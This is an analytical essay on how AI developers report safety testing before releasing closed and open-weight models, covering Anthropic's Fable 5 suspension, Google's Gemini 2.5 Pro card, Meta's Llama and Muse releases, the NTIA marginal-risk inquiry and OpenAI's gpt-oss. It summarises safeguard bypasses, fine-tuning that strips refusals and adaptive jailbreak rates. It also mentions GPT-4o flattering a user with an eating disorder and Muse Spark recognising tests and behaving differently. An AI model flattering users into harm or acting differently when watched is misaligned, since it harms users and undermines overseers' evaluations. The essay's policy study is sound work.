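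Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. With the right prompting, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, treated this as a safety problem to fix and wrote that he hoped the model would then return to general release, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if governments applied the same standard to every company.

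Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. These were the company's own tests, and it had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

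In this case too, Anthropic had worked on safety before launch. The company, outside organisations and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. The Amazon researchers still found something new, as Anthropic had predicted somebody would. Because the model was closed, Anthropic could act on the discovery for every user at once.

The dispute also shows a drawback of being able to withdraw a model. An authority can order a suspension on evidence the developer considers weak, and every customer then loses access, including those the order did not mention. This gives a hospital or software company that relies on the model a reason to prefer weights that nobody can switch off.

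### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 without publishing a model card, calling it the company's most capable model. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was coming. A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published any.

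Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, three weeks after people had begun using the model. In it, the company said that it would publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at intervals. The technical report came out in late June, about three months after the model's first release.

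Critics thought the delay broke Google's promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models, including safety test results. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google said it was inaccurate to suggest that it had reneged. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as a release. Google labelled the model a "preview" while making it widely available to American college students. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August 2025 asking Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access. There is little room for this argument with open weights, because releasing a preview that anyone can download is already irreversible.

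Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested that the model card was thin because Google either had not finished its safety tests or was holding back the finished results until the full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google's statements support the second explanation, but outsiders could not check them. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether government testers had examined the model. In August, it said the UK AI Security Institute had been among its testers.

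If Google's account is accurate, it delayed only the publication and could still have acted on a serious objection. That does not explain why Google could not publish six pages about its completed tests on launch day.

### Harm, theft and the limits of withdrawal

Withdrawing a model does not undo the harm it has already done. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the faulty version was in use for several days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement, and received it. The rollback came too late for anyone who had already acted on such a reply. Similarly, banning an account does not remove dangerous instructions that the user has already saved.

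OpenAI assumes that an attacker seeking to build a biological weapon would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice. This assumption matters because it keeps s small for a closed model in the rule p < B / (L × s), where s is the share of harm that later action cannot avert. OpenAI supports it with a detailed study of the steps an attacker would have to take, but concedes that someone may discover a new way around all the safeguards after launch. A cyberattack might also need far less time than a biological attack.

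Theft of the weights would remove the advantage. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures include more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying something as large as a model's weights would take long enough for staff to notice. Anthropic designed these controls mainly against sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, so the best-equipped governments remain a threat. OpenAI lists similar measures for ChatGPT agent, but *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of its system card, calls the company's security standard vague and says outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that the company had met it. A developer that launches before reaching a verdict therefore relies on its security as well as its safeguards.

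A closed developer is also not justified in putting off work merely because it can. Before ChatGPT agent launched, the UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked broadly against early versions of the agent's biological safeguards, and OpenAI patched them all. If that testing had been left until after launch, malicious users might have found the same attacks first. A model also becomes harder to withdraw once many people depend on it, as Anthropic's protest at the suspension suggests.

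After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI moved more of its work to before launch, even though it had undone the update within days. It added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour, even if its only evidence was its testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to explain known limitations when announcing updates, including minor ones.

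## Meta's Llama documentation from 2023 to 2026

Meta could not have withdrawn any of its Llama models the way OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. The company published four generations of Llama weights between February 2023 and April 2025, launched a closed model called Muse Spark in April 2026, and returned to open weights that August. If irreversibility had shaped its reporting, Meta should have tested versions retrained to cause harm, compared each model with what people could already get elsewhere, and acknowledged that the release was final, all in the documents for the open models. Meta made comparisons from the beginning. It explicitly promised to test retrained versions in its 2026 safety policy, but its main documents for the four Llama generations do not mention that it could not withdraw the weights.

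### The first LLaMA and the leak

*LLaMA* (2023), by Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta, describes four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta announced them on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence. The paper reports tests for toxic language, social bias and false statements, but none for help with weapons or cyberattacks. The largest model scored as slightly less biased on average than OpenAI's GPT-3 on a test of social stereotypes. In the attached model card, Meta's researchers warned against building products on the models without further risk evaluation.

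Meta also briefly trained the largest model to follow instructions, which raised its score on a broad test of knowledge by about five points. So Meta had seen before release that a little further training could noticeably change what the model did, but it had looked only at whether the change made the model more useful.

About a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets users copy files from one another's computers. Meta said it still believed its approach balanced responsibility and openness. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask what risk assessment the company had done before release. They complained that LLaMA would write a letter begging for money in which a fraudster poses as the recipient's son, while ChatGPT refused to. They also argued that a company can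 update and control a centralised model more effectively once abuse appears. Their letter was an early official version of the argument from irreversibility, and it came a month before Meta released Llama 2.

Meta had written its paper for researchers who had agreed to a licence, but within days the leak made it the main safety document for a model that anyone could get. A developer that sends weights to many outsiders, even under a restricted release, would do better to write its safety analysis for the public from the start.

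### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, this time for commercial use as well, and published a long research paper the same day. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 350 people attacked the models during development, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Meta measured progress by the number of prompts per person per hour that produced a harmful answer. For the smallest model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attack and retraining. Meta also tested whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, but reported only that the findings were marginal and that it had dealt with them.

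Meta held back one model, with 34 billion parameters, because it had not had time to test it sufficiently against attacks. This is the clearest sign in the Llama papers that Meta treated testing as a condition of release. Meta did not say it delayed the model because released weights cannot be recalled, but the delay makes the most sense on that assumption.

Human raters judged the answers that Llama 2 and several other models gave to about 2,000 hostile prompts. The other models included open-weight ones such as Falcon and closed ones such as ChatGPT. The ratings showed which models gave unsafe answers more often, but not whether Llama 2 gave criminals any help that the others did not.

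The tests also covered only part of what Meta released. Along with the chat models, which it had trained to refuse harmful requests, Meta published the base models they were built on, which had no such training. Meta had left toxic text in the training data because it thought people might want to use the models to detect hate speech, and because a model that had seen such text would need fewer examples to learn to avoid it. It therefore advised developers to add significant safety training before using the base models, but a malicious user could ignore the advice.

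Fine-tuning could also remove the chat models' refusals. In October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had almost eliminated refusals in the largest chat model for less than $200. Meta could have run the same experiment in an afternoon before release, and readers would have learned more about the risk of the weights from it than from another round of hostile prompts.

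### The Llama 3 uplift studies

Meta released Llama 3 in two stages. In April 2024 it published models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a model card, and promised a research paper later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, by Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, came out in July, together with updated versions of those models and the much larger and most capable one, with 405 billion parameters. By then, the first models had been available to download for about three months.

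"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" includes two uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. For the cybersecurity study, Meta recruited 62 of its own staff, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems. Each volunteer first attempted a hacking challenge with the open internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405B model. Neither the experienced nor the inexperienced volunteers did significantly better with the model. Because everyone used the model on their second challenge, practice might have made it look more helpful than it was, so the lack of a significant improvement is somewhat more reassuring.

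In the study of chemical and biological weapons, teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious attack plan that covered acquiring an agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Some teams had no relevant formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or in planning operations. The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model with web search, tools for running calculations, and hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had preloaded. Specialists scored each plan for scientific accuracy, detail, and the chances of avoiding detection and succeeding, and went through several rounds of review to reduce differences in their judgements.

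Meta found no significant improvement from using Llama 3, either overall or when it analysed the 70B and 405B models, or the chemical and biological scenarios, separately. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks. Meta says it calculated beforehand how many teams it needed, but it published neither that number nor the size of the differences it found. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the study ruled out a moderate improvement or only a large one.

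Grattafiori and colleagues also had the 70B and 405B models attack a simulated network on their own. The models were good at finding open ports and services but failed every time they tried to exploit a weakness.

### Whether Meta only measured refusals

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues criticise how developers had assessed recent open-weight models, citing the Llama 3 paper as one example. They write that such reports estimate harm by how often a model refuses unsafe prompts, and that this method has a key flaw because it tests the released version, which a determined attacker may retrain.

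This criticism is unfair to Meta about refusals. The uplift studies measured what people achieved, and the simulated attacks measured what the models could do. Meta also gave the chemical and biological teams search tools and a scientific library, so it was trying to find out what a resourceful user could get from the model, not only how often the model refused.

The criticism is right about the released version, though. Meta did not report removing the models' refusals, or training them further on weapons or hacking, for either uplift study. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a team might gain nothing either because the model lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to share it. Only the first would be reassuring about publishing the weights. The simulated attacks are less ambiguous, since the models tried to exploit weaknesses and failed. Removing refusals would not have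 fixed that, but training the models on hacking exercises might have helped.

People without formal training are unlikely to retrain a large model themselves, but they can download a version that someone more skilled has altered. The study gave its teams the standard version, and it would have been more informative if some had used an altered one. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be harmful, as a test, before publishing it in 2025, so by then at least one large company considered such testing practical.

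### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Their model card has a short section on severe risks. For cyberattacks, Meta said it had identified the abilities an attacker would need, tested Llama 4 and comparable models for them, and concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable a catastrophe. For chemical and biological weapons, it said it had applied tests designed by experts and done additional red-teaming, but did not report the results. It gave no scores for either risk.

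This was less than Meta had published for Llama 3. Meta did not release a research paper with the models, and it does not appear to have published an equivalent of the Llama 3 paper since. The tests may have been at least as thorough as the earlier ones, but outsiders have no way to check.

Meta also promoted Maverick with a high score on LMArena, a website where users compare answers from anonymous models, but the score came from an experimental chat version that differed from the one people could download. The score measured which answers users preferred, not safety, but the same mismatch would be much more serious in a safety report.

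### Meta's policies for severe risks

Two months before releasing Llama 4, Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), which sorted advanced models into three levels of risk. A model was "critical" if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, and "high" if it would help significantly but not decisively. Meta would not release either kind until safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate", the lowest level. The same levels applied to open and closed models, but Meta promised to consider how it planned to release a model and which tools attackers might combine with it.

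Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 successor, goes much further on open release. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it promises to first train the model in the dangerous field to estimate the most capability anyone could draw out of it. When Meta tests its safeguards, it assumes that attackers on a closed service can only send clever prompts, while attackers with the weights can also retrain the model. At least as written, the framework answers the criticism by Wallace and colleagues.

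The comparison with existing models also becomes more systematic. For each new model, Meta picks similar models, both its own and other companies', runs the same tests on them and includes the results in its report. Under the policy, an outcome counts as catastrophic only if people could not already achieve it with existing tools and without general-purpose AI.

In this policy, Meta uses irreversibility mainly to describe catastrophes, not the publication of weights. The policy covers a catastrophe only if it would be immediate or beyond repair. Meta does recognise that opening a model changes the risk, because it promises to update its safety report promptly if it moves a model from closed to open release. But the deadline for the original report is the same for open and closed models. Meta promises to publish it "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which allows it to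 publish the weights first.

One of the standards for safeguards is hard to apply to open weights. Meta gives the example of accepting a model that refused or answered safely at least 80% of the time on a test of questions relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time under each attack in a typical set. An attacker who can retrain the model can reduce refusals to almost zero, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. If Meta counts such attackers, as it promises to, refusals alone could hardly make a "high" model safe enough to publish. On a strict reading, Meta could publish weights only if the model stayed below "high" even after hostile retraining, or if it had some protection that retraining could not undo.

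### Muse Spark

In his July 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. On 8 April 2026, the company launched Muse Spark, which The Decoder described as Meta's first model without open weights. Meta said in the launch post that it had tested the model extensively before deployment, but the full safety report is dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the launch.

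In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta concluded that without safeguards the model would count as "high" risk for chemical and biological weapons. It launched the model after adding refusals, systems that detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over longer periods. With these in place, it rated the remaining risk as "moderate or lower". The detection and monitoring work only while the model stays on Meta's servers, so the lower rating depended on the form of release.

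Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on the obstacles it thought an attacker would find hardest. On chemical threats, Muse Spark scored 66.7, the best open model scored 53.3, and the other two scored zero. On biological threats, the best open model scored slightly higher than Muse Spark, 56.3 to 50.0, and on carrying out an operation the two tied at 92.0. These figures partly support the argument that Meta could safely have published the weights, because one open model already did about as well on two of the three tests, but it was only one model and Muse Spark was clearly ahead on chemistry.

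Muse Spark refused or answered safely 98% of the time on the biological test used in Meta's policy, but its safeguards were weaker under attack. When an automated attacker adapted its approach over several turns of conversation, Muse Spark produced content that broke Meta's rules in 44.6% of cases, compared with 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Outside testers found a few other ways past the safeguards, and Meta patched most of them in its own app before launch.

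Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta investigated and found that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch. A developer that publishes weights has more reason to resolve doubts about its test results before release, because it cannot recall the weights afterwards.

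### Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that people can run on their own computers, under a licence that allows almost any use. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives it 35 points on a general index of ability, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick and 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's closed model at the time.

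Meta published a model card for Glimmer. According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer*, Meta assessed the model before release, rated its risk as moderate or lower in all three areas covered by its policy, and decided that it was not capable enough to count as "Frontier AI". Meta promises a full safety report only for frontier models, so this decision exempted Glimmer. It is reasonable to exempt weaker models.

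The exemption is less straightforward because Meta trained Glimmer partly to imitate the outputs of Muse Spark, which it had placed in the "high" category before safeguards. A model that learns from a much larger one usually acquires only part of its knowledge, so Meta's rating of Glimmer may well be right. But readers would want to know how much of Muse Spark's ability in chemistry and biology Glimmer picked up, and whether further training could restore the rest. Meta's own policy calls for that kind of test before it publishes the weights of a frontier model, and a short account of the result would have taken little effort.

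Meta no longer controls every copy of its *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026). Another user has reproduced it on a Hugging Face page for a model named Optime-30B. Readers of such a page have to work out whether the model there is the one Meta tested.

### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of a far larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Fortune (2026) had reported in August that the company planned to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that open weights raise their own considerations and that the company therefore gave the model additional safety training. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), the reason is that people can modify such models and deploy them independently.

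Meta had therefore recognised the difference and acted on it, but with a measure that further training can remove. In the same announcement, Meta invited developers to retrain the model and recommended software for doing so. It said the model had met the thresholds for release under its policy, by then renamed the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon".

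In April, Meta had put the original Muse Spark in the "high" category before safeguards and relied partly on monitoring to reduce the risk. The October model was a later version without that monitoring, so readers needed to know how it had passed. Meta may have retrained it to be harmful and found it less dangerous than expected, found the additional safety training unusually hard to undo, or judged that other open models already offered the same abilities. Each explanation would require different evidence, and Meta did not indicate in its announcement which applied.

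Meta also launched a closed model, Muse Wonder, that month. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that it came with a model card and that Meta again promised a full report soon. Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, this model too was "high" risk for chemical and biological misuse.

| Release | Weights | Main safety document at launch | Fuller report |
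|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Open | Research paper | The same paper |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | Open | Model card | July 2024 |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Open | Model card | None apparent |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Closed | Launch post | Dated 20 days later |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Open | Model card | Not required by Meta's policy |
| Muse Wonder, October 2026 | Closed | Model card | Promised "soon" |
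| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Open | Model card | Promised "soon" |

The delay is easier to defend for Muse Wonder, which Meta can still change or suspend if a reader of the full report finds a serious mistake.

### Meta's case for openness

Meta has defended publishing weights from the beginning, partly on safety grounds. The Llama 2 team argued that many outside researchers would find flaws that one company would miss, and that sharing the models would spare small businesses the cost of training their own. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Zuckerberg added that customers want to keep their data private and do not want to depend on a supplier that can change its model or terms. He expected hostile states to steal closed models anyway. He also argued that if everyone has good models, large institutions with more computing power can defend themselves against small groups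 that misuse the models.

He also acknowledged that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving Llama away did not cost it the revenue that a company like OpenAI would lose. By 2026 Meta was selling access to its Muse models, so a lack of revenue to lose cannot fully explain its return to open weights.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day as Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg puts more weight on power. He finds it inherently problematic to claim that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it, and he calls a balance of power the foundation of safety. The US government's order against Claude Fable 5, a closed model, cut off every customer for weeks, which gives his view some support. Fortune reports that he also presented open American models as a way to challenge Chinese models that had come close to the American frontier.

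These are serious reasons for publishing weights, but most have little bearing on when to publish the safety report. A small business gets the same benefit from a model that arrives a few weeks later with a full report, and the balance of power hardly changes in that time. Competition with China is the best argument against waiting. It would be stronger if the report had required a long delay, but Meta announced its plan to open Muse Spark 1.2 more than nine weeks before it published the weights, and had been running earlier versions since April.

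Zuckerberg does want more scrutiny before release, although not necessarily by the public. In June, President Trump had ordered a voluntary government review of advanced models. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026), Zuckerberg would prefer close cooperation with the government to a rigid process and timetable. Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ* adds that he objected to a 30-day review period and proposed that companies share unfinished versions of their models with the government during training. He also said that Meta's board would decide whether new models met safety criteria it had approved.

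Officials who received a model during training would have more time to find problems than in a 30-day review, and they could object while Meta could still change the model. The board could also refuse a release that management wanted. Neither arrangement would help a company deciding whether to build on Muse Spark Open. On the day of release, that company had to rely on the model card and Meta's assurance that the model had passed.

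## The US government's 2024 inquiry and the marginal-risk reply

In 2024 Meta commented on an inquiry by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Meta said the government should judge open weights by the risk they add to what closed models and older technologies already make possible. This is the marginal-risk reply to the argument from irreversibility: if a release gives criminals nothing they could not get elsewhere, it matters much less that nobody can undo it. The NTIA used the same test in its own report.

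### The inquiry and its mandate

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights, then report on their benefits, their risks and possible rules. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) on 30 July.

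NTIA accepted the facts behind the argument from irreversibility. Its *Background* chapter explains that developers who publish weights cannot rescind access or moderate how people use the model. It cites Mistral AI, a French company that released a model as a torrent, which put it beyond any one party's control. NTIA writes in its *Public Safety* chapter that a release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed".

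NTIA's *Policy Approaches* compares three policies. The government could restrict the publication of weights through bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. It could monitor the risks and prepare to act. Or it could leave developers alone and perhaps even subsidise open models. NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

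### Why NTIA chose monitoring

In 2024, NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could get from the internet. It thought the added risk of cyberattacks was unclear and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's skill.

Restrictions would also hinder the outside research that might supply the missing evidence, and developers in other countries could keep publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech. It was also hard to decide which models to restrict. The inquiry concerned models with at least 10 billion parameters, but people were already making fake sexual images with much smaller ones.

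Irreversibility did shape the monitoring plan. NTIA's *Recommendations* warns that once an open-weight model has a capability, removing it from circulation may be impossible, so restrictions work best before that point. The agency therefore wanted the government to watch closed models for early signs of what open ones would soon be able to do. It called the time between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and in an open one the "policymaking runway". For each risk, officials would choose warning signs, set thresholds and prepare responses in advance.

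NTIA acknowledged two weaknesses in the plan. The government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks. And evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released the dangerous model. If that model had open weights, the evidence would help officials deal with later models but come too late for that one.

Despite the lack of evidence, NTIA recommended that the government decide which models should be tested before developers make the weights widely available, and that the results be public as far as possible. This is close to the conclusion of the argument from irreversibility, although it would apply only to models the government selected.

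### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which appeared as the consultation was starting, contains the fullest statement of the marginal-risk approach. Its 25 authors were mostly academics, but some worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub.

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. More people can get open models, customise them freely, and run them on their own hardware. The developer cannot rescind access, and cannot monitor or moderate use. They write that "open release of model weights is irreversible". But these properties are the same whether someone uses a model for fraud or for bioweapons, so they cannot show how much harm a particular release would add. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps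 for estimating that added harm for each type of misuse.

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is likely to be.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens, or could happen, without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the existing risk, given those defences.
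5. Consider how easily people could build new defences, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases. The first was the use of AI to find security flaws in software. Attackers already had tools for this, including programs that feed software unusual inputs until it breaks. Defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, and some companies paid outsiders to report them. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated the search with open models. They also doubted that the operator of a closed model could reliably tell whether a user looking for flaws was a criminal or a security engineer. They concluded that the marginal risk was low.

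The second case is fake sexual images of real people. This harm also existed before open image models, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 such images of women. But open models made it much worse. Someone could fine-tune a model on pictures of a particular person, and people with no expertise could then use it. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, so nobody could realistically stop them spreading. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak.

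The second case shows that marginal risk can be high even when the harm is not new. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but it took skill and time. Assessors therefore have to consider how many more people could cause the harm, and how much more easily, as well as whether it was possible before.

The researchers also applied their framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said the gaps did not make the studies wrong, but meant that the studies could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk. The gaps do not show that the risk was low, either.

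### What the reply does to the argument

Suppose a company wants to publish a model, and an equally capable one has been available to download for six months. Anyone who might misuse the new model can already use the old one. Even if the company could recall its model a year later, criminals would switch to the other, so the recall would prevent very little harm. In the rule p < B / (L × s), L is then only the harm the release adds, so the company can accept more uncertainty and needs less evidence before releasing the model.

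The evidence is also easier to collect. The company only has to estimate whether its model would help an attacker noticeably more than the one already available, not how much harm it could do in the world. The research organisation GovAI agrees in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. NTIA adds that the comparison promotes fairness by helping governments avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

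The marginal-risk reply works well for a company whose model is less capable than several public models. It is much weaker for the first open model to reach a new level of ability, because no equivalent is already available to download.

The framework also covers only known risks, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, and irreversibility matters a great deal for unknown ones. It is somewhat reassuring if a similar model has been public for a year without trouble, but two models with similar test scores can still have different faults.

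Even a sound comparison can go out of date, and a revised one comes too late for weights already published. The low rating for finding software flaws assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting more evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks. NTIA's finding on weapons also became outdated quickly, because in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices.

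### How small increases accumulate

If every developer compares its model with the latest one available, the baseline rises with each release. Suppose a policy allows any release that increases the total risk by no more than 5%. After 15 releases that each add the full 5%, the risk has more than doubled, though every developer has followed the policy. These figures are invented, but the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) warns of the same gradual increase, which it calls a "boiling frog" scenario. It says companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk they will tolerate and keep that limit stable.

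Irreversibility makes this worse for open weights. If a closed model raises the baseline, its developer can lower it again by improving the safeguards or withdrawing the model. The increase from an open-weight model lasts as long as people keep copies, unless someone builds better defences, which the 2025 edition notes can offset it.

One remedy is to measure marginal risk from a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Meta's 2026 policy has elements of both.

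With a fixed baseline, the developer of the fifteenth model might have to withhold it because of danger that the first fourteen created, even though withholding it would not remove that danger. A useful report would therefore give both the increase in risk over today's models, which helps the developer decide whether to release this one, and the increase since a fixed date, which shows everyone else how much the total risk has grown.

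Competition adds to the problem. GovAI found that some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Two companies with such policies could each cite the other as justification. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* attacks marginal-risk reasoning as an excuse, comparing AI companies to a badly secured virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Other laboratories' carelessness would hardly make that acceptable. The post is right about the excuse, but the comparison fits poorly when a model duplicates one already in circulation, because a second laboratory, unlike a duplicate model, adds another chance of an accident. NTIA had also rejected the excuse, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

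### Comparisons with closed models

Developers often have to compare an open model with closed ones, because the most capable models are closed. Models with equal scores can still pose different risks, because only the closed model keeps its operator's safeguards. A fair test would compare the open model after hostile retraining with the closed model as attackers can use it, including through known ways around its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues likewise want assessors to test closed models' safeguards rather than assume they work.

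Readers also need to know which models the developer chose. Meta did not name the open models in its Muse Spark report, so outsiders could not repeat the tests or check whether it had left out a more relevant model.

### The debate in 2026

In the 2026 edition of the review, Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk as one approach to open weights and call it complex in practice, partly because the effect of a release depends on what people later do with the model. They repeat the warning about accumulation and do not settle whether open-weight models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or receive exemptions from reporting rules.

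They are firmer about testing, and write that to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should release open-weight models only after both the usual evaluations for closed models and additional tests that account for hostile fine-tuning. They accept that the benefits of openness may outweigh the risks for models too weak to be dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading closed models are now less than a year ahead of leading open ones, based on an index that combines 39 tests of general ability. The gap can be smaller in a dangerous field. According to Zhang, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge in August 2025. NTIA's inquiry alone took nine months from the executive order to the report, so a government that waited for a closed model to show a new danger would have little time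 to act before an open one caught up.

### What the developer still has to report

The marginal-risk reply changes what a developer must report but does not remove the duty to report. That a model adds little risk is a factual claim that could be wrong, and Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. If a developer relies on this claim to justify publishing the weights, outsiders need to see the evidence while the developer can still decide not to release them.

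Such a report would identify the comparison models and give results for them and the new model on the same tests, with hostile retraining wherever an attacker could do it. It would cover whether the new model is cheaper or easier to use, and how much the risk has grown since a fixed date. It would also include the assumptions behind the result, as the framework's last step requires.

Supporters of the marginal-risk reply also want some safety reporting. Kapoor and colleagues oppose heavy burdens on open developers without good justification, but they ask those developers to be transparent about which safety measures they have taken and which they leave to others. Tse and colleagues similarly limit their framework to open models near the frontier in risky fields, but argue that warning levels should be stricter for open weights than for closed models.

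A developer could therefore justify releasing a model in a few pages if it shows that the model is clearly less capable than several public ones. A developer about to release the most capable open model yet cannot rely on that comparison, and should report in full before anyone can download the model.

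## OpenAI's gpt-oss documentation

OpenAI also commented on NTIA's inquiry in March 2024, explaining how it thought a developer should test a model before publishing the weights. That advice applied to OpenAI itself on 5 August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It was the only developer in Casper and colleagues' survey to report tests after hostile fine-tuning.

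### OpenAI's advice in 2024

OpenAI (2024) called the ability to modify open models and give them new abilities one of their most useful properties, but malicious people can modify them too. OpenAI therefore told NTIA that a rigorous assessment should cover the changes an attacker could realistically make, including fine-tuning. It added that the developer may be unable to rely on safeguards around the model.

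OpenAI drew on its own experience with hosted models. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service, partly so that it could adjust access if harmful uses emerged. Later it worked with Microsoft to find and stop state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which it could not have done if the weights had been public.

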